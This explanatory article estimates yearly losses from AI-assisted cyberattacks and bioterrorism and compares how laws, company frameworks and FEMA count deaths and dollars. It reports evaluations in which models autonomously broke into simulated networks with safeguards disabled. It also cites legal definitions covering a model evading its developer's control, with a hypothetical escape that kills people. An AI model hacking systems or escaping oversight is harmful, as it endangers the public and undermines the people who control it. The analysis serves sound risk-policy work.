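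A limit on single incidents doesn't account for damage that accumulates from many small crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year in damage, an amount some companies have called catastrophic, even if no single attack stood out. They note that the EU's code of practice for AI developers covers "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and doesn't require the harm to come from a single event.

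But $1 billion is a very low limit for a yearly total, since a 0.2% rise in cybercrime would reach it. The LessWrong question *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* asks whether the same reasoning would mean banning any useful improvement to software, because criminals use software too. This is a good objection to a fixed limit on gross harm, but a weaker one to a limit on net harm, because ordinary software helps many more law-abiding people than criminals. Either limit would be hard to enforce from crime statistics. The range for the baseline is $900 billion wide, so even a 20% rise due to AI would not show up clearly.

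### Newer models

Newer models have overtaken the ones in the paper. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

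AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The results therefore show what the models can do without safeguards or active defenders, and aren't a success rate against real companies.

In the paper's formula, raising the success rate against large companies from 60% to 100% increases the total only from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion. The larger change may be in the two highest tiers, where Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI gives almost no help. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the level above High, because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

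If the extra attempts in those two tiers succeeded as often as existing attackers' attempts do, the yearly total would rise by only about another $3.4 billion, to about $83 billion. But successful attacks of the kinds that cause average losses of more than $1 billion would increase from one every 380 years to one every seven years. The yearly total is a poor measure of this danger because most of it comes from millions of small crimes.

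AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matches a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Once criminals have such a model, keeping an equally capable one private prevents much less harm. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, and says the gap has broadly held. If releasing a closed model would add $18 billion of harm a year, restricting it for four to seven months would prevent about $6 billion to $10.5 billion.

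## AI-assisted bioterrorism: estimating deaths per year

A biological attack does most of its harm by killing people, so the natural measure of the risk is a human ALE, in deaths per year. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calculates this ALE for lone attackers and very small groups who release a virus to start an epidemic. The estimate leaves out governments, larger groups and other weapons.

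No one has successfully carried out such an attack, so there are no past losses to average. Righetti instead splits the yearly loss into parts, as SaferAI did for ransomware.

### Six inputs

expected deaths a year = number of people × share able to make a virus × share who would succeed outside a laboratory × share who would try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The first five inputs multiply to an ARO, and the last is the human SLE. An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti grades the evidence for each input:

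| Input | Main basis | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the education and money | US data on degrees and wealth, scaled to the world | High |
| Share able to make a known virus | Surveys and interviews with experts | Low |
| Share who would succeed outside a laboratory | Judgment | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Past terrorism and polls on extremism | Low |
| Chance of an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | Low |
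| Deaths in an epidemic | Records of natural epidemics | High |

Righetti then asks what would change if AI passed two capability thresholds. One is a laboratory threshold: in a randomized trial, AI raises the share of graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. The other is a planning threshold: with AI's help, such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The central values are as follows, with arrows for those that change:

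| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed outside a laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

The last row is the product of the others. The third row is a success rate, as Righetti's text defines it. The results table labels it as the share of people who would be caught, but that reading doesn't come close to the published results. In total, the expected number of attacks rises from about 8 to 57 per 1,000 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%.

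PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks without AI's help, but with it, STEM graduates account for 60% because they far outnumber PhDs.

The planning threshold doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that AI would help people avoid being caught, but that the people it newly enables would be less capable to begin with, and that the two effects cancel out.

Nearly half of the increase comes from another assumption, that more STEM graduates and others would try if they knew AI could help them succeed. If the share who try did not double, the yearly chance of an epidemic would reach only about 0.7%. One of Righetti's reviewers declined to raise this input because that seemed "too speculative."

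The starting rate is just as uncertain. Righetti's appendix puts the average chance that a given person would seriously attempt this at about one in a billion a year, with a range of one in 5 billion to one in 50 million. The table uses 30 in a billion for STEM graduates. If the one-in-a-billion rate applied to everyone except the PhDs, and still doubled with AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.12% to only 0.28%.

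### The published results

Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations to combine the uncertain inputs. The results, with 90% ranges in parentheses, are:

| | Baseline | AI passes both thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

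If AI or other tools also helped people find new viruses able to cause epidemics, the yearly chance would be 1.3% and expected deaths would be 52,000 (4,000–985,000).

As in the ransomware results, the ranges show uncertainty about the long-run average, not how much deaths vary from year to year. At a yearly chance of 1.05%, about 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic. The rest would have at least 10,000 deaths each, and some could have millions.

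### The headline figures are medians

Righetti's central estimate for deaths in an epidemic is 2.5 million. Multiplying this by the yearly chances gives about 3,750 deaths a year at baseline and 26,000 with AI, almost twice the published figures of 2,000 and 14,000.

This is because the published figures are medians. Righetti calls the 2,000 a median when discussing how the results change with each input, and the summary chart marks the 50th percentile of the simulations. But the 2.5 million is close to a mean. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million, has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

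An ALE is a mean, so it has to give full weight to the possibility that the risk is much higher than the best guess. Righetti doesn't report the mean of the simulations, but a lognormal curve fitted to the 90% range for the AI scenario gives a rough idea of it:

median = √(1,200 × 305,000) ≈ 19,000

σ = ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 79,000

Here σ (sigma) measures the spread of the curve, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution. The mean is about four times the median. The fit isn't exact, since the curve's median is 19,000 rather than the published 14,000, but multiplying 14,000 by the same ratio still gives about 58,000 deaths a year.

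The same fit gives a baseline mean of about 9,000, so the additional ALE is about 70,000 deaths a year. Scaling up the two published medians instead gives about 50,000. Both estimates are far above the 12,000 that Righetti gets by subtracting one median from the other.

About half of the fitted mean comes from the highest 5% of the curve, where the evidence is weakest, which is a good reason to distrust the exact figure. But the gap doesn't depend on extreme values alone. If values above 305,000 were capped at 305,000, the mean would still be about 53,000.

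Righetti warns about this in the instructions to reviewers. In an invented example, an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. Righetti gives the average as 1.4 million deaths, with two-thirds from the worst case. The correct average is 1.045 million, with 96% from the worst case, so the example supports the warning more strongly than Righetti says.

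The historical record has the same problem. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. The evidence for this input was graded "high", but the average still depends on how an analyst treats extremely rare events.

### How 12,000 deaths became $100 billion

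Righetti converts the additional deaths into money by valuing each at $8.75 million:

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

The report rounds this to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. The $8.75 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL), based on US government guidance and adjusted for inflation, and covers only the deaths. Righetti estimates epidemics also cause about $570,000 of economic damage per death, which would bring the total to $112 billion.

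According to the appendix, lower values are defensible for a worldwide estimate, and $3 million is one option. Using $3 million would reduce the total to $36 billion. But the choice between median and mean matters more than the choice of VSL. At $8.75 million each, 50,000 to 70,000 additional deaths come to about $440 billion to $610 billion a year.

The report's conclusion gives ranges of $10 billion to $1 trillion and 1,000 to 250,000 deaths. At $8.75 million per death, 250,000 deaths would come to $2.2 trillion. Righetti also reports the deaths separately because the choice of a value of a statistical life (VSL) is a moral judgment. Readers who reject the $8.75 million figure can still use the rest of the estimate.

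### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Each could enter values for the six inputs, see what they implied, and then give a different final answer. The median responses for expected deaths a year were:

| | Baseline | AI passes both thresholds | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 12,000 |
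| All 11 reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 6,000 |
| The six experts | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 2,000 |

The reviewers' central estimate of the increase is half of Righetti's, and the experts' is a sixth of Righetti's. At $8.75 million a death, the reviewers' increase would be worth about $53 billion and the experts' about $18 billion. Righetti describes the reviewers' results as similar, which is true given how wide the ranges are.

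The experts' answers also show why it is risky to subtract one group median from another. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while their median estimate of expected deaths rises by only 40%. The median answer to each question can come from a different person, so the medians may be inconsistent with each other.

The reviewers' wide ranges again imply much higher averages. Lognormal curves fitted to the ranges for all 11 reviewers give means of about 19,000 deaths a year at baseline and 66,000 with AI, an increase of 47,000. These figures are rough because each end of the ranges is a median of 11 answers.

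The reviewers read Righetti's reasoning before answering, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Reviewers still disagreed so much about some inputs that their 90% ranges did not overlap.

### The chance of passing a death threshold

A larger survey avoided this problem by asking people who had not seen Righetti's estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that Righetti also worked on, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

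These percentages look like Righetti's, but they don't measure expected deaths. An epidemic that kills 100,001 people and one that kills 50 million both count once. To get expected deaths, an analyst also needs the average size of the epidemics that pass the threshold:

expected deaths = chance of passing the threshold × average deaths when passed + expected deaths from smaller epidemics

Ignoring the smaller epidemics, the same forecasts could mean:

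| Average deaths in an epidemic above the threshold | At 0.3% a year | At 1.5% a year | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 (the minimum) | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| 2.5 million | 7,500 | 37,500 | 30,000 |
| 20 million, about the toll of COVID-19 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 240,000 |

The human ALE is the area under the loss exceedance curve, and each forecast gives only one point on that curve. Two experts who both answer 0.3% may therefore have estimates of expected deaths that differ by a factor of 200.

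The median expert in the survey put the yearly chance at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza viruses. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Since the baseline is 0.3%, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the additional risk. However, they include keeping the weights of leading models private, and some developers of capable models let anyone download the weights.

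Most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched them. Taken literally, the forecasts imply a yearly risk of 1.5% from that point on. The same institute later surveyed a different group, and the results suggest that few forecasters drew that conclusion.

### A laboratory trial lowers the forecasts

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had matched the virologists. The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Both this question and the earlier one covered accidents as well as attacks, but this one was slightly broader because an outbreak counted if it caused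 either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

The "or" in that question makes the answers even harder to convert into a human ALE, because an outbreak could cause $1 trillion in economic damage while killing far fewer than 100,000 people. The probability therefore doesn't imply a minimum number of deaths per outbreak.

The forecasters also predicted the result of a trial directly relevant to Righetti's laboratory threshold. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

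| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Because there were so few successes, the 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate is wide, from about ten percentage points lower to seven points higher. That is evidence that mid-2025 models had not passed Righetti's ten-point threshold, although the trial was shorter than the three months Righetti specifies and used different tasks. People with AI still tended to get further through the steps, and in an analysis of all the tasks together, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

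The internet-only result isn't comparable to Righetti's estimate that 1% of STEM graduates could make a virus unaided, though it may look much higher. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and Righetti's figure allows for people giving up. Righetti expects only about 16% of those willing to work on an attack for a month to continue for six months.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the yearly risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. At an average of 2.5 million deaths per outbreak, expected deaths fall from 7,500 to 5,000 a year. That difference of 2,500 is about as large as Righetti's whole baseline.

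Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a larger effect. The median estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold gain in practical skill would slightly more than double these forecasters' original estimate of 0.3%, whereas the earlier panel had raised its estimate fivefold for success on a written test. The groups and questions differ, but a laboratory result seems to be stronger evidence of danger, so the earlier panel may have read too much into the test.

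AI passed the virology test years earlier than most experts expected, but then helped novices much less than forecasters predicted. Virologists predicted the trial's results least accurately. Their median forecast was 40% success with AI, compared with the superforecasters' 16%. That ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but it is still a reason for caution about Righetti's estimate of who could make a virus, which relies heavily on expert opinion.

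The trial's result is also becoming outdated. Forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but models have kept improving. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52% on the virology test, where experts average about 22%.

### Why a 2026 analysis set no biological threshold

In the July 2026 paper where they estimated the additional harm from cyberattacks at $67.9 billion a year, Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply their formula to biological attacks, but concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a quantitative threshold. They discuss the chance that an attack succeeds but give no figures for the number of attempts or the harm from each, so they don't estimate expected deaths.

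Nobody can check these estimates against events, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the success rate and the deaths per attack are all hypothetical. By contrast, an analyst who overestimates how often ransomware succeeds can correct the mistake using later attacks. More expert elicitation could narrow the range of estimates or explain why experts disagree, but it couldn't show that the estimates were right.

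They conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of both expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack and a suitable test of AI models. For cyberattacks, they could use a simulated network that a model has to break into from start to finish. They found no biological test that covers the whole process, that researchers across companies accept, and on which models still have room to improve. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on written laboratory plans by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. Anthropic tested few people and published no margins of error, so these differences could be due to chance.

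Many tests measure knowledge, which may no longer be the main obstacle. Suppose an attack needs a planning stage with a 90% chance of success and a practical stage with a 1% chance, so the chance of completing both is 0.9%. Perfect advice on planning would raise the total only to 1%, but help that raised the practical stage's chance to 10% would raise the total to 9%. This argument depends on planning already being easy. If planning had only a 10% chance of success, perfect advice on it would make a successful attack ten times as likely.

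Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the threshold they would set if experts had estimated AI's effect on each stage. AI would cross it if it raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of a Monte Carlo simulation, and only if the increase came from the practical stages. Using a high percentile instead of the median is cautious because the possibility of a large effect can trigger the threshold before experts agree that one is likely.

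The proposed estimate would measure harm from AI-assisted bioterrorism in casualties instead of dollars. Deaths are the natural unit, and California's SB 53 already has a threshold for deaths, so converting them to dollars would add a disputed number unnecessarily. The conversion would be made only to compare biological attacks with cyberattacks.

Their conclusion is compatible with Righetti's estimate. Righetti calculates how many deaths to expect if AI passes certain thresholds, with a low estimate of 1,200 a year. Anterola and colleagues are looking for a reliable way to tell whether a given model has passed such a threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers one way to test this, but it took eight weeks, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

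## Laws, surveys and frameworks that count deaths and dollars separately

Righetti published expected deaths alongside their dollar value, so readers who reject the conversion can ignore it. Legislators and AI companies mostly don't convert deaths to dollars. They set one threshold for people harmed and another for money lost, and count an event that passes either one as catastrophic.

### California's two tests

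California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property"

Either outcome counts only if it arises "from a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight. The oversight requirement excludes much of the crime in the earlier estimates. If a ten-person ransomware group directs the AI, for example, the attack doesn't count, however much it costs.

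Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law sets no maximum frequency for catastrophes, and it doesn't settle whether, for example, a chance of one in 1,000 a year is "material."

The single-incident condition can also rank dangers differently from a yearly measure. An AI system that killed 40 people every month would cause 480 deaths a year but never meet the death threshold. A system expected to kill 60 people in one accident per century would meet the threshold when that accident happened, though its human ALE is 0.6 deaths a year.

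Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, kills 49 people and destroys $999 million of property. The incident passes neither test, while one that seriously injured 51 people and damaged nothing would pass. Legislators could close this gap by adding the two harms as shares of their limits:

people ÷ 50 + property damage ÷ $1 billion > 1

The incident scores 0.98 + 0.999 = 1.979, almost twice the limit. But this formula counts each person killed or injured the same as $20 million of property. To close the gap this way, legislators would have to accept a price per person, which they can avoid by using two separate tests.

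### New York's law and OpenAI's definitions

The current text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two limits, single-incident condition and list of conduct. It excludes falls in share value from property damage, so a stock market reaction to an AI accident doesn't count toward the $1 billion limit. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

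Legislators in both states roughly halved the number of people in their earlier limits and left the dollar figure unchanged. The original New York bill covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 lists limits of more than 100 people or more than $1 billion.

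OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set the bar high to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, instead includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would far exceed the newer document's threshold for deaths but fall below the older one's.

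The older definition may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

### A survey with ten kinds of harm

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks could be between 2025 and 2030. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

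The levels cover ten kinds of harm. They use numbers for physical harm, property damage and financial loss, but only descriptions for others, such as damage to democratic norms. Examples of catastrophe include more than 1 million deaths and more than $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% over the five years, assuming nobody takes extra precautions against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

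An analyst can't turn these probabilities into an ALE, because the survey combines all ten kinds of harm into one level. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives a 21% probability for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate, that is about 4.7% a year. If each one killed a million people, the human ALE would be 47,000 deaths. If each one instead cost $100 billion and killed nobody, the financial ALE would be $4.7 billion and the human ALE zero. Axios introduces the results as a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions," but the experts' answers also include catastrophes in which nobody dies.

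Under the definitions published by MIT FutureTech, an event that causes several kinds of harm is rated by the worst one alone. An event that kills 900,000 people is "severe" whether it also costs $9 billion or nothing. The dollar scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts.

### The prices these limits would imply

If the two limits in each pair described equally bad outcomes, dividing the money by the number of people would give a price per person:

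| Source | People | Money | Implied price per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Earlier versions of both | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| MIT, start of "severe" | 100 killed | $100 million | $1 million |
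| MIT, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The OpenAI row uses the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions." The highest price in the table is 1,000 times the lowest.

Setting these limits doesn't require accepting any of the prices, because the word "or" makes either outcome sufficient without making the two equal. Similarly, a driver can break the law by speeding or by drinking too much, but this doesn't mean that a certain amount of alcohol is equivalent to driving ten miles an hour faster.

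The history of the two laws supports this reading. Halving the number of people in the threshold doubled the implied price of a life from $10 million to $20 million, but there is no sign that legislators had changed their minds about what a life is worth. If the MIT researchers had meant their figures to equate deaths with dollars, they would be valuing a death at $1 million in a severe event and $100,000 in a catastrophic one. They more likely chose round numbers separately for each kind of harm.

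SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so the $20 million per person implied by its limits isn't the price of a life. The definition also isn't adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the $1 billion limit will be worth half as much in about 24 years, while the limit for people will stay at 50.

The implied prices matter if someone uses the limits to set priorities. If a company spent the same amount to prevent each of two equally likely incidents, one just over each limit, it would be treating harm to 50 people as equivalent to a $1 billion loss.

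### Yearly measures of human loss

Regulators of dangerous industries have several ways to measure deaths without pricing them. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person will die from a hazard in a year. Expected deaths per year is the annual loss expectancy (ALE) counted in lives. An F–N curve shows the frequency (F) of events that kill at least N people, for every value of N.

In this invented example, AI controls a fleet of delivery robots and a gas terminal:

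| | Delivery robots | Gas terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal accidents | 2 a year | 1 in 500 years |
| Deaths in each | 1 | 1,000 |
| People exposed | 10 million | 4,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2 | 2 |
| Average individual risk a year | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 | Practically zero | 1 in 500 years |

The terminal and the robots have the same expected deaths, but people near the terminal face 2,500 times the individual risk, and only the terminal could kill hundreds of people at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an individual risk to the public as intolerable if it is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The robots are within both limits, while the terminal exceeds the first by a factor of five and the second by a factor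 of ten.

An F–N curve resembles a loss exceedance curve, but it counts separate events rather than yearly totals, so it suits a law about single incidents. Adding up F for every N from one upward gives the expected deaths per year. For the terminal, F is 0.002 for every N from 1 to 1,000, which adds up to two expected deaths per year.

A regulator can limit the whole curve by setting a maximum frequency for each number of deaths, N. If that maximum is proportional to 1/N, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites uses 1/N² instead, so such accidents must be 100 times rarer. Unlike an ALE, the Dutch rule gives extra weight to large disasters.

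The British limit for accidents uses almost the same number of people as SB 53, but it also includes a frequency. Legislators couldn't copy that frequency directly, because the limit applies to a single industrial site. Righetti's estimate of a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic is about 50 times the British limit, but it covers lone attackers and very small groups worldwide, whichever AI model they use. A government would need to choose a limit for all AI models together and then divide it among developers.

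Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that companies first set an explicit limit on risk, then use risk models to work out which AI capabilities would push risk above it. Companies would make most decisions by testing for those capabilities, because risk estimates are still unreliable. One of the paper's examples limits how much an AI system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage, but leaves both the increase and the amount of damage blank.

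Anterola and colleagues followed this proposal in estimating the yearly harm from cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to do the same for biological attacks. They report that nine of the twelve company safety policies that the research organization METR examined contain capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. OpenAI's newer framework includes estimates of both severity and probability, but sorts models into tiers by what they can do. Neither the two state laws nor OpenAI's frameworks set a maximum frequency for events that kill a given number of people, so the step that Koessler and co-authors put first is still largely undone.

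### Ranks and risk budgets

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, rank harms by severity instead of pricing them. They argue that numerical scores are often arbitrary, and cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database gave the same incident different severity ratings. They take incidents from a public collection, use people's judgments to order the harms by severity, and calculate how each type of harm is concentrated across the severity levels. Political and physical harms ranked as the most urgent. The ranking of harm types stayed stable when the researchers added errors to the judgments or changed the severity ordering.

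A ranking like this can help an organization decide which harms to look at first but, like other severity ratings and incident counts, it can't provide an ALE.

Combining ranks into one score also has the same problem as averaging severity ratings. Vei and colleagues compare their metric with the Criticality Index, which averages ranks, and note that the two are linear transformations of each other when both use the same rankings. If level 1 means bruises, level 2 broken bones and level 3 deaths, five bruises plus five deaths have the same average rank as ten broken bones.

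*CENTRY*, by Banerjee and Raju, by contrast puts all harm into one number. It proposes software that continually estimates the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and models and adjusts the system to keep the total within a risk budget. An operator might allow 4 units of risk from data, 2 from hardware and 4 from models, for a total of 10. Estimated risks of 1, 1 and 7 would satisfy the criterion even though the models exceed their allowance, because it compares only the totals.

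Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the method needs a definition of loss and of acceptable budgets for each field of use. A budget in dollars requires putting a price on deaths, while a budget in deaths would not count a billion-dollar theft that kills nobody. An operator could run separate budgets for deaths and dollars, but would then have no rule for comparing a change that reduced one with a change that reduced the other.

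### Choosing between safeguards with two figures

Suppose a city can afford one of two safeguards for the AI that controls its traffic lights, and both cost the same:

| | Deaths prevented a year | Damage prevented a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard A | 3 | $10 million |
| Safeguard B | 1 | $60 million |

The main advantage of separate figures is that the analyst doesn't have to impose a disputed price for a life on everyone who uses the estimate. R-BED keeps non-financial harms separate for this reason. The table also shows that choosing B saves an extra $50 million a year but leads to two more deaths, a trade-off that a single total would hide. If one safeguard prevented more deaths and more damage than the other, the city could choose it without putting a price on life.

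The main disadvantage of counting deaths and dollars separately is that the two figures don't rank a pair of safeguards when one prevents more deaths and the other prevents more financial loss. The problem grows with the number of harms counted, and one safeguard will rarely be best on all ten kinds in the MIT study.

Choosing between A and B still implies a price per death prevented, even if no official states one. A saves two more lives and B saves $50 million more, so the break-even price is $25 million per death. If the city chooses B on these numbers alone, it has valued preventing a death at no more than $25 million. Unstated prices can also be inconsistent. A city that chose A and then refused to spend $5 million on a crossing expected to prevent one death could save more lives with the same money.

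The prices per death implied by the legal and company limits would lead to different choices. At SB 53's $20 million, A is worth $70 million a year and B $80 million. At the $100 million implied by OpenAI's definition, A is worth $310 million and B $160 million. This is another reason not to treat those limits as prices, since they weren't written to settle a question like this one.

Separate figures for deaths and dollars seem better for a published estimate or a legal trigger, because people with different values will use the same numbers. For a choice between safeguards, an analyst can add the break-even price and let the city decide. Officials then need to agree only on whether preventing a death is worth more or less than $25 million, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value. They would probably agree at once if the break-even price were $50,000 or $5 billion.

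## Converting deaths into dollars

City officials can choose between two safeguards by asking whether preventing a death is worth more than a break-even price. An agency that ranks thousands of places or hundreds of threats can't do this for every pair, so it needs a single scale. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has one for natural disasters, the National Risk Index, which estimates the average yearly loss from 18 hazards in every US county. The index converts deaths and injuries into dollars and adds them to property damage.

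### How FEMA adds people to property

FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* gives the formula for each hazard:

expected annual loss = exposure × annualized frequency × historic loss ratio

This is ALE under other names. "Exposure", which is the value of the buildings or crops in the hazard's path or the number of people there, corresponds to asset value. The annualized frequency is the ARO. The historic loss ratio corresponds to the exposure factor. FEMA's *Historic Loss Ratio* defines it as the percentage of the exposed buildings, crops or people that FEMA expects a county to lose in one occurrence of the hazard.

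For an invented county with one tornado every two years, the calculation might be:

| | Exposure | Frequency | Share lost per tornado | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | $20 billion | 0.5 | 0.03% | $3 million |
| Agriculture | $400 million | 0.5 | 0.1% | $0.2 million |
| People | 200,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 deaths, or $2.74 million |
| Total | | | | $5.94 million |

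The last step uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $13.7 million. FEMA's explanation of the method uses $11.6 million for each death or ten injuries, but that figure is probably out of date. FEMA appears to have switched from the US Department of Transportation's VSL for 2020, which was $11.6 million, to the one for 2024, which was $13.7 million. FEMA's *Tornado Risk Index Rating, County, National Risk Index* (2025) describes the December 2025 version of the data, which is in December 2024 dollars. Risk and Response's *Top Hazards by Life-Safety Loss ($/yr)*, an unofficial ranking of Indiana counties based on the index, gives FEMA's value as $13.7 million per death.

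FEMA initially didn't put a dollar value on deaths. It measured some hazards by building damage and others by the number of people harmed, then scored each county against all the others for each hazard. Adding up those scores treated every hazard as equally costly nationwide, although historic losses from hurricanes were more than 8,000 times those from volcanoes. FEMA solved this problem by converting deaths into dollars.

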